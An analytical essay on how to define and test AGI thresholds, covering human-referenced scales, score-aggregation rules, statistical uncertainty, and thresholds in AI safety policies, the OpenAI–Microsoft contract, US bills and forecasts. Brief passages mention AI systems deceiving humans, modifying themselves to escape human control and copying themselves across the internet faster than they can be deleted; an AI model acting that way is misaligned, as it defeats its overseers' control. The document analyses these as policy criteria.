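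The models' estimates for the world population also differed. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates were off from the reference figures by 9 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 45. If both models were compared with the same reference figures, their estimates differed from each other by at least 36 points on average, so at most one model can be close to the truth.

Small errors matter more for rare abilities, because the scale is logarithmic. If the true success rate is 3% and a model estimates 0.3%, the error is 2.7 percentage points, less than the average on ICAR, but it moves the question by a whole level. A low average error on questions that many people can answer is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate at levels 3 to 5.

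### Language models as judges of the human standard

In this method, language models rate the questions and estimate how people would do, and the result becomes a standard for judging language models. Romero and colleagues deny that this is circular. Besides the foot argument, they point out that the human data only fix the scale, and that the choice of unit matters less than whether the instrument places people and machines correctly. Once the scale exists, a tester can put any group on it, and might find, for example, that PISA pupils are above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

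The method passes the substitution test, since "the share of people that these five models estimated in 2025" mentions neither AGI nor the system under test. But a scale based on human ability has to be based on measurements of some people. Here the models estimate how billions of people whom nobody tested would perform, so the standard is only as good as those estimates.

Shared mistakes are the larger danger. Suppose language models are bad at counting the letters in a word and therefore estimate that only 5% of people can do it, when the true figure is 50%. This error places such questions exactly one level too high. A new model that learns to count letters then gets credit for an ability that supposedly only one person in 20 has. Asking five models would not reveal the mistake if all five make it. Giving them the correct answer, as Romero and colleagues do, helps with questions they can't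 solve but doesn't show how hard people find those questions.

An author can reduce this problem by naming the models that make the estimates and freezing the estimates at a date. The models should also come from a different developer than the system under test, and testers should check some of the estimates against real people. If 3% of adults can answer a question, a random sample of 1,000 adults would let testers place it on the scale to within about 0.2 of a level. This doesn't work for a question that one person in 10,000 can answer, because the sample would probably include nobody who succeeds. For such questions, testers could examine specialists and multiply their success rate by their share of the population.

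*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, avoids the world estimates, calling the extrapolation "too fragile for now." It uses actual TIMSS results for 13- and 14-year-olds instead, which support a narrower claim than one about humanity. To represent someone at about the top fifth, the analysts invented a pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails all the others. By this measure, language models overtook good pupils of that age between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales that allowed a comparison.

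The post also reports that at least one model has since passed level 5 on every group of scales. ADeLe has no questions above that level, so the higher scores are extrapolations. On some scales, more people reach level 5 than the rule of thumb suggests. For comprehension, where the base is 1.6, about one person in ten reaches it (1.6⁵ ≈ 10), or one in 33 on the fitted line, instead of one in 10,000.

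Another approach treats groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. The research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts. It uses four abilities because one number was not enough. Most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite.

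They had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, people's position on the scale remained uncertain. In six of ten runs, the best models of August 2026 ranked above the average person at abstract puzzles, and in the other four they ranked below. Any method would face the same shortage of human test results.

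### The OECD's described levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relied on experts instead of population estimates to build its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-level scales released in trial form in June 2025. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 describes problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search. Level 5 describes performance that reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

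The experts order the levels by how hard they are for AI, and rate the state of the art at the highest level where some system performs reliably. They use benchmarks where these exist, and otherwise rely on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. This lets the OECD cover abilities that have few tests, such as social interaction. The published ratings date from November 2024. The table shows the seven scales that don't concern robots or the handling of objects, as the OECD describes them.

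| Scale | Rating, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Language | about 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 for specialised planning software; language models ranged from 1 to 3, depending on the aspect |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |

These ratings describe AI systems from the GPT-4o period and are too old to use as a guide to current systems. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for that year.

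Expert judgement leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The creativity scale places current systems at level 3 because their output can be surprising, but it also states that most generative systems struggle to produce such output. For vision, the raters examined 120 applications and found three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also surveyed computer scientists and collected ratings from GPT-4o, so a language model contributed to these human-referenced ratings.

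The same level can also cover very different systems. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both received level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a good memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems. The rating alone wouldn't help someone choose between them.

The bigger difficulty for a definition of AGI is that the same level corresponds to different human standards on different scales. Level 5 for vision means seeing as well as people do. For creativity, level 4 matches the general population, with tasks such as writing a wedding speech, and level 5 matches world-class creators, with tasks such as writing an internationally bestselling autobiography. The level 5 example for metacognition is an assistant finding a computer file with a name like "eclipse" and emailing it to a colleague, which many office workers could do.

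The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales refer to average people and others to experts, and lists this as something to improve. It still offers level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That benchmark would currently require the eyesight of an ordinary person and the talent of a famous novelist. Several systems might meet it between them, because each rating describes the best that any AI system can do on that scale. An author who borrows the OECD's levels should therefore name the reference population for each scale and require a single system to reach the required level on every scale.

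## Turning scores into a yes-or-no verdict

The strictest way to combine scores is to require a single system to reach the human level on every scale. Other rules are more lenient, and the same system can pass under one rule and fail under another.

The most familiar rule takes the average, so strong abilities make up for weak ones. A share rule counts how many tasks or abilities reach the line and ignores how far the others fall short. A minimum rule looks only at the weakest score. Between the average and the minimum lies a family of formulas called generalised means:

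> M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The s values are the n scores, and p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For scores of 90 and 10, the average is 50, the geometric mean is 30, the harmonic mean is 18 and the lowest score is 10.

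### One profile under seven rules

A hypothetical system scores at these percentiles among adults on ten abilities: 99, 99, 98, 95, 90, 85, 70, 60, 45 and 10. Human level here means the median, or 50th percentile.

| Rule | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | at least 50 | 75 | pass |
| Geometric mean | at least 50 | 65 | pass |
| Harmonic mean | at least 50 | 46 | fail |
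| Simple majority | median or better on 6 of 10 | 8 | pass |
| Nearly all | median or better on 9 of 10 | 8 | fail |
| Average with a floor | average of 50, nothing below 5 | 75, lowest 10 | pass |
| Minimum | median or better on all 10 | lowest 10 | fail |

An average also depends on how high a single score can go. Percentiles stop at 100, which limits how much one superhuman ability can raise the average. If the tester instead scored speed as a multiple of the median adult's, a calculator that was 1,000 times as fast at arithmetic and scored zero on nine other abilities would average 100 times the median adult's score.

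### Above the median on all ten abilities

A short calculation shows that few people would pass a minimum rule with the line at the median, as in the second profile Burnell and colleagues describe.

If the ten abilities were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be the chance of ten heads in a row, (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But abilities are correlated. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of 122 published test batteries, found that every average correlation among the cognitive and mathematical abilities it covered was positive, and that most were 0.3 or higher.

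If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the answer is exactly 1 in 11. To see why, take eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and call them Y₀, Y₁, … Y₁₀. Let a person's score on ability i be:

> Xᵢ = (Yᵢ − Y₀) ÷ √2

Y₀ lowers or raises all ten scores together. Each difference has a variance of 2, and dividing by √2 reduces it to 1. Any two scores share only Y₀, so their correlation is 1/2. Means, variances and correlations determine a joint normal distribution, so these scores have the same joint distribution as the ones we assumed.

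The median of each score is 0, so the person is above the median on ability i whenever Yᵢ is greater than Y₀. They are above the median on all ten abilities only if Y₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, or about 9%.

The same argument applies to the share rules. Y₀ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of the ten abilities, from zero to ten. About 45% of people (5/11) would pass the rule that requires six abilities, and 18% (2/11) would pass the rule that requires nine.

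For other correlations ρ, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give a formula that can be evaluated by computer:

> P = average of Φ(Z × √(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)))ⁿ

Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x, and n is the number of abilities.

| Correlation between every pair | People above the median on all ten |
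|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

Real test results fit this pattern. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (Iverson and Karr, 2021) analysed the scores of 730 healthy American adults on five tests of memory, speed and mental control. Only 11.9% reached the median for their age on all five, rising to 17.8% among those with at least 16 years of education. The formula gives 11.9% for five tests if the correlation between tests is about 0.35. At that correlation, about 1 person in 21 would be above the median on every one of ten tests.

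Correlations vary between pairs of abilities. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* reports an average correlation of 0.29 between social or emotional abilities and abstract or spatial reasoning, compared with 0.74 among the reasoning abilities. A battery that includes social cognition, as Burnell and colleagues' does, is therefore harder to pass in full than one made up of reasoning tests. But a score that combines many tasks contains less random error than a single test, which raises correlations. A fair guess is that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 10 people would pass on all ten broad abilities.

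### Is that a flaw?

If most people should pass a test for general intelligence, the rule is flawed, because it would reject a competent accountant with a poor sense of direction and a bad memory for faces.

Calling the standard "the median human" doesn't help, because someone at the median on all ten measures wouldn't be typical. The US Air Force had this problem when it used average body measurements to design equipment. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, checked 4,063 airmen against ten body measurements, counting roughly the middle 30% on each as average. Of the 1,055 men of average height, 302 also had an average chest circumference, 143 of those also had an average sleeve length, and none were average on all ten measurements.

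The strict rule still has some merit. Human weaknesses are usually mild. In Iverson and Karr's sample, 91% of people scored above the bottom 2% on all five tests. A machine's weaknesses can lie far outside the human range. People also work with others who are good at different things, but if a firm runs a thousand copies of one system, they all have the same weakness.

These considerations favour a floor that most people would clear. If the ten abilities have correlations of 0.5 with one another, about three-quarters of people are above the 5th percentile on all of them. An author who wants to capture ordinary human generality could combine such a floor with a majority rule. Requiring the median on every ability makes more sense when the question is whether one system could stand in for almost any adult at almost any mental task. The author should then describe the threshold as "no ability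 below the median", not as "human level".

### Rescoring GPT-5 for balance

The choice of rule also affects how close a system seems to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* averages a system's scores on ten equally weighted abilities. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look fairly general with no long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 58% in the original figures, which he recalculated using generalised means.

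| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Averaged over all p from −1 to 1** | **7%** | **24%** |

The last row is Fourati's proposed measure, which averages over the whole range of p as a compromise. He considers the ordinary average too generous and the strictest means too harsh, since they fall almost to zero for any system with one severe weakness. A pure minimum also shows no progress unless the weakest ability improves.

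Most of the fall from 58% to 24% comes from GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of one in a million. If the floor were 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, and the combined measure about 36% instead of 24%. Yet nobody could tell these floors apart with an ordinary test, because a system that fails 100 memory tasks in a row could easily have a true success rate of 1%.

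Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its average would be 61%, only three points higher, but by his formula the combined measure would more than double, to about 55%. That increase is reasonable if memory is the bottleneck for everything else, but exaggerated if the system can do most work without it.

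Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Fourati also warns that no such percentage is meaningful unless the tests cover every essential ability.

The rescoring doesn't change the verdict on GPT-5. *A Definition of AGI* requires an average of 100%, and each ability is worth at most ten points, so a system passes only with full marks on all ten abilities. At that threshold, the average, the geometric mean and the minimum always give the same verdict. They can differ on how far a failing system is from passing, and they can give different verdicts if the pass mark is below 100%.

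### The first system to match people at everything

Under a minimum rule, AGI arrives only when the last ability reaches the human level. AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than a human at many of them, and may seem "very super-human".

The argument assumes that abilities improve unevenly, which has been true so far. It would fail if developers held back the strong abilities until the weak ones caught up, but they have little reason to. In the invented profile, the weakest ability has to rise from the 10th percentile to the 50th. By then, the abilities already at the 99th will probably have improved too.

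"Human-level" is therefore a poor label for a single point in time. If AI systems first pass the human median on one of ten abilities in 2020, on a sixth in 2026 and on the last in 2034, a majority rule dates human-level AI to 2026 and a minimum rule dates it to 2034. Many of the effects people expect from AGI could arrive between those dates, or earlier, since some depend on only a few abilities. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. Reporting the date for each ability avoids having to pick one year.

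AI Impacts considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which a machine could make up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman by this standard, even though it lacks a person's range of abilities. Requiring a minimum level of every ability would exclude the microscope and still let a system qualify before it matched people at everything.

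### Results near the line

Every score is an estimate, so a threshold also needs a rule for close results. Suppose a tester gives 400 tasks to a system and to 100 randomly chosen adults. The system solves 62% of the tasks, and the average adult solves 58%.

Another set of tasks might have given a different lead. For each task, the tester takes the system's result (0 or 100) and subtracts the percentage of adults who solved it. If these differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the choice of tasks contributes a standard error of 50 ÷ √400 = 2.5 points. Another group of adults might also have scored differently. If individual adults' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the choice of people contributes 12 ÷ √100 = 1.2 points. Together they give:

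> standard error = √(2.5² + 1.2²) = 2.8 points
>
> 95% confidence interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 2.8, or about −1.4 to 9.4 points

The interval includes zero, so the tester can't rule out that the system is slightly worse than the average adult. The verdict should be "undetermined". Testers can allow for this verdict by declaring a pass only when the whole interval is above the threshold and a fail only when the whole interval is below it.

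The author has to decide in advance whether, when a result is undetermined, it is worse to wrongly apply the AGI label or to wrongly withhold it. If a company wants to advertise that it has built AGI, the burden of proof should be on the company, so an undetermined result shouldn't earn the label. If crossing the line triggers safety precautions, it is more prudent to treat an undetermined result as having crossed it.

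More data narrows the interval, but confirming a small lead takes a lot of it. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of four points, the tester would need about 4,200 tasks with 100 adults, or about 1,300 tasks with 1,000 adults. Running the system ten times on each of 400 tasks reduces the randomness in its answers, but the tester still has only 400 tasks. Treating the repeated answers as independent makes a result look more precise than it is, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for the repetition. It also calculates how many test items are needed to detect a given gap between two models.

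The minimum rule makes these problems worse. A system good enough to have a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests has only a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent. False passes matter less, because a system with one ability below the line still has to pass that ability's test by luck. For the claim that a system beats people on "at least one" ability, false passes are the greater risk. If the system only equals people on all ten, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a lead, the chance of at least one false lead is 22%.

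Retesting has a similar effect. If a developer keeps repeating such a test with new tasks until the system passes, a system exactly on the line has a 40% chance of passing within 20 attempts. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, evaluators would explain how they handled multiple comparisons, how they decided when to stop testing, and which analyses they had planned beforehand.

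A confidence interval doesn't cover every kind of error. Burnell and colleagues also warn about poor or repetitive tasks, and about tasks that measure something other than the intended ability. If a memory test lets the system look up the answers, adding 1,000 questions will narrow the interval, but the test still won't measure memory.

Courts have faced the same difficulty with human test scores. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) concerned whether Joseph Smith, a prisoner sentenced to death in Alabama, was intellectually disabled, which would make his execution unconstitutional. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, along with other evidence. Smith had scored 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78 on five tests. The lowest score had an error range of 69 to 75, spanning the cutoff. The state suggested several ways of combining the scores, including the median (74), the average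 (74.6), the highest score and the overlap between the error ranges. None of the experts who examined Smith had used any of these methods.

The trial judge called it a close case, turned to evidence of how Smith coped with daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal without deciding how courts should combine several scores. Someone writing an AGI threshold can specify, before any system takes the test, how to combine results and what further evidence will decide a close case, such as a second battery built in the same way.

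## Checking the thresholds in safety policies, contracts, laws and forecasts

Most published thresholds omit much more than a rule for close cases. A company's safety policy usually specifies which workers AI is compared with, a contract may specify only who decides whether the threshold has been met, and a bill in Congress may specify neither. Listing the details a threshold specifies is a quick way to check whether anyone could apply it.

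### Safety policies

AI companies revise their safety policies, so anyone quoting a threshold should say which version it comes from. The table shows thresholds for automating AI research from three policy versions published in 2025.

| Policy | What the model must do | Reference period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | none |
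| The same policy, next level | bring about two years' average progress in one year | early 2018 to early 2024 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | 2024 |
| The same framework, next level | act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | 2024, for the speed |
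| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI algorithms, at comparable cost | none |
| The same framework, a separate threshold | speed up AI progress substantially | "historical rates" |

None of these thresholds is circular, since a tester can understand all of them without knowing what AGI is, but they are underspecified in different ways. Anthropic's first threshold refers to a narrow population that only Anthropic can recruit from and that the company could change unintentionally. If models take over the simplest research tasks, Anthropic may hire only people who can do harder ones, which would raise the standard for "entry-level". Tying the threshold to a written job description from 2025 would keep the standard fixed.

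Google DeepMind's wording includes cost, which most thresholds omit. But "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A system that could replace only the team with the most routine work would meet the threshold only on the first reading.

The engineer assistant in OpenAI's threshold is hypothetical, so a tester has to estimate how much giving one to every researcher in 2024 would have raised output. A tester who estimates 15% will declare the threshold crossed much sooner than one who estimates 50%.

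Fixing a reference period matters most for thresholds about speed. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles every year from 2024 on. Progress is then four times as fast in 2026 as in 2024 and eight times as fast in 2027, so it crosses a fivefold threshold in 2027 if the reference period is 2024. If the reference period is always the previous year, progress is only ever twice as fast and never crosses the threshold.

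Two measurements can also give the same number while measuring different things. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, two years' progress in one year, is also a factor of two. But the policy measured progress in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and compared it with an earlier period. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show whether a model crossed that threshold.

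Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons usually have a different structure. They concern how much a model helps people, so a tester compares people who have the model with people who don't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes such experiments as human uplift studies:

> uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline tools

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help. Fixing the year means that small gains across releases are counted together. In an invented example, 4% of novices complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 16% with last year's AI models and 18% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 14 percentage points against 2021 and two points against last year. If the threshold were ten points and the baseline moved with each release, a company could add two points at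 a time and never cross it.

"Novice" needs to be defined as carefully as "expert". In OpenAI's framework, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A tester who recruited biology graduates would probably see more successes without AI than one who recruited engineers, and might therefore measure a different uplift from the same model.

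Phrases such as "meaningful help" become testable once a company states which results would count. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report on a model should give the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and say whether the company registered them before testing. It should also state how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also mentions that some companies report results only for models with safeguards on. Those models can look safer than they would be if a user got around the safeguards. A threshold for a dangerous ability should therefore require a test with the safeguards off.

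### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had since agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

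The profit figure passes the substitution test, because accountants can count dollars without knowing what AGI is. It also passes the pass-or-fail test. But profit is a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system for placing advertisements, while a system that could do any office job might lose money if competitors sold the same service cheaply. Judging whether a system is "capable of generating" the profit is also difficult, because someone has to predict profits that nobody has earned yet.

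As a contract term, though, the profit figure was a reasonable way to protect the return Microsoft wanted before it lost access to the technology. The companies could have called the condition a profit cap without mentioning AGI.

The October 2025 agreement instead relied on the expert panel, which would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The public announcement did not include the names of the panel's members or the standard they would apply.

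Having a panel verify AGI replaces a definition with a procedure. The companies can find out whether AGI has arrived by reading the panel's decision. But if AGI is whatever the panel verifies, the panellists' only criterion is their own future decision. The definition is circular for them, so each has to bring a standard from elsewhere.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar case in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In many games the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer still has to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". An AGI panel resembles an ordinary scorer if it has a written standard to apply, but without one it is close to playing scorer's discretion.

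The outcome then depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Suppose 40% of qualified experts hold a view of AGI under which a certain system qualifies, and 60% hold a view under which it doesn't. If the companies draw five experts at random and follow the majority, the chance of a "yes" is:

> 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 32%

All five may judge the system's abilities accurately, and another five could still reach the opposite verdict.

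There are still good reasons to use a panel. Courts ask juries whether a driver took reasonable care because nobody could list every careless act in advance. Businesses send disputes to arbitrators for much the same reason. A panel is easiest to justify when everyone bound by its decision agreed beforehand to use it, its members have no stake in the result, and they have to give reasons. The October 2025 clause met the first condition for revenue, since the money at stake belonged to the two companies. A panel that decided when a law applied to everybody would also need a published standard and a right of appeal.

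The date of 2030 replaced the panel in April 2026 and can be checked without experts. It suits the two companies, which mainly wanted to know when the revenue payments would stop.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any AI system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

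The human comparison fills none of the five blanks. The summary also does not specify who may make the modifications, or how much time and money they may take and still be done "easily".

Small changes in wording matter too. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This may only be a journalist's shorthand, but it sets a different standard from "match or exceed" across "a broad range". Suppose a system is ahead of people in 35 of 100 domains, level in 20 and behind in 45. It matches or exceeds people in 55 domains, which is surely a broad range, but beats them in only 35.

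An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses similar language for a milder purpose. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A loose threshold does little harm if crossing it leads only to an evaluation. It matters more in the Sanders and Casar bill, because people who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

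The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. This definition isn't circular, because the bill defines superintelligence separately. Taken alone, though, it nearly fails the pass-or-fail test, because reading, planning and writing code could all lead to superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine a useful AI system without any such characteristic.

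A list of six characteristics narrows the definition. Among them, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. None of these descriptions includes a threshold. A program that bluffs at poker can deceive humans, so a tester who wanted to exclude it would have to add one.

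Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes another item on the list, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. "Greatly" is vague, and METR's estimate of a doubling is a borderline case. "Automate" could refer to one step of the research or all of it. The sponsors said in a September press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are already developing. That follows if a court reads "automate" as the sponsors did, but a court could also take it to mean automating the whole research process.

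Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill could use the same kind of threshold as the companies, for example a rate of progress five times the 2024 average, sustained for three months.

The bill's comparison with human ability also fits its stated purpose poorly. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as preventing companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A system could outperform accountants, lawyers and programmers and still stop when told to, while one that is worse than people at most jobs could copy itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it.

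### Compute and revenue

The bill's other main threshold avoids people altogether. Stan reports that the temporary pause would apply to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. Engineers can estimate that number from a standard approximation, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

> training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Two assessors with the same training records would nearly always agree on whether a model crosses it.

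Laws already use thresholds based on training compute and revenue. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, regardless of what their models can do.

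Compute is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to ability and becomes less reliable over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the new model would fall well below a threshold set at 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones that used their compute less efficiently.

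The two kinds of threshold work better together. A compute threshold is cheap to apply, so it can determine which systems must be tested, and a comparison with human ability can then determine what happens to them. This limits expensive testing to a few systems, but the compute threshold needs regular revision so that capable models don't go untested.

### Forecasts

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of a question about when machines would overtake human workers. The median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

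Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the median was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a later date, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

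More likely, the two wordings made respondents think of different things. Those who got the occupation version first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off than picturing "every task" did. Whatever the cause, specifying the missing details would not have removed the gap between the answers, because both versions left out the same details.

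These dates are a record of what researchers expected in 2023, when expectations were already changing quickly. In the previous year's survey, the median dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Framing the question differently, while keeping the same definition, shifted answers by another 10 to 15 years. Anyone quoting such a forecast should therefore include the question.

Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" gives forecasters a more specific threshold. It requires a system to do all the tasks that most people typically perform, but leaves the conditions open. Because the list would be long, few people could do everything on it, so even a minimal AGI would have to do more of these tasks than most people can.

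In Legg's proposed test, teams spend months searching for weaknesses, so the threshold also depends on how hard they search. A system that fails one ordinary task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. A forecaster would need to know the size of the teams as well as the number of months.

The forecasting site Metaculus removes most of this uncertainty by listing the tasks. Its question about the first general AI system requires one unified system to do four things:

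- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from its parts
- average at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice tests in academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% on every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The third item combines an average with a floor, and the last two need no human baseline. Two assessors would agree on most of the list, though they might disagree about how expert the judges in the Turing test should be. However, one could object that the list settles the question by choosing tasks few people care about. A system might do most office work and still be unable to build the car, so the forecast would resolve years after the event people were interested in.

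*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments reassess their plans when they see concrete signs of progress. Its examples include AI completing "multiweek software engineering projects" autonomously and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The second example gives a percentage without stating what is being measured. If AI wrote 90% of a laboratory's code, ran 60% of its experiments and chose 10% of its research questions, an assessor could put the total above or below 50% depending on whether they counted working hours, spending or decisions.

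### Who writes, certifies and revises

A complete threshold can still be a bad public standard if the company it applies to also decides when it has been met. Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework examines a definition separately from the people in charge of it.

The first part rates the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. **Operationalizability:** whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
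2. **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across domains that its author fixed in advance.
3. **Autonomy:** whether it states if the system must set its own goals or may simply follow prompts.
4. **Reference standard:** whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
5. **Procedural stability:** whether old results remain interpretable after a revision, and whether revisions apply only to later tests.

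The autonomy criterion covers how much guidance a model needs, which none of the five blanks covers explicitly. A model that writes an excellent report from a detailed outline may produce nothing useful when told to "find out what our customers want". A tester can record the guidance given under "conditions", but many authors forget to.

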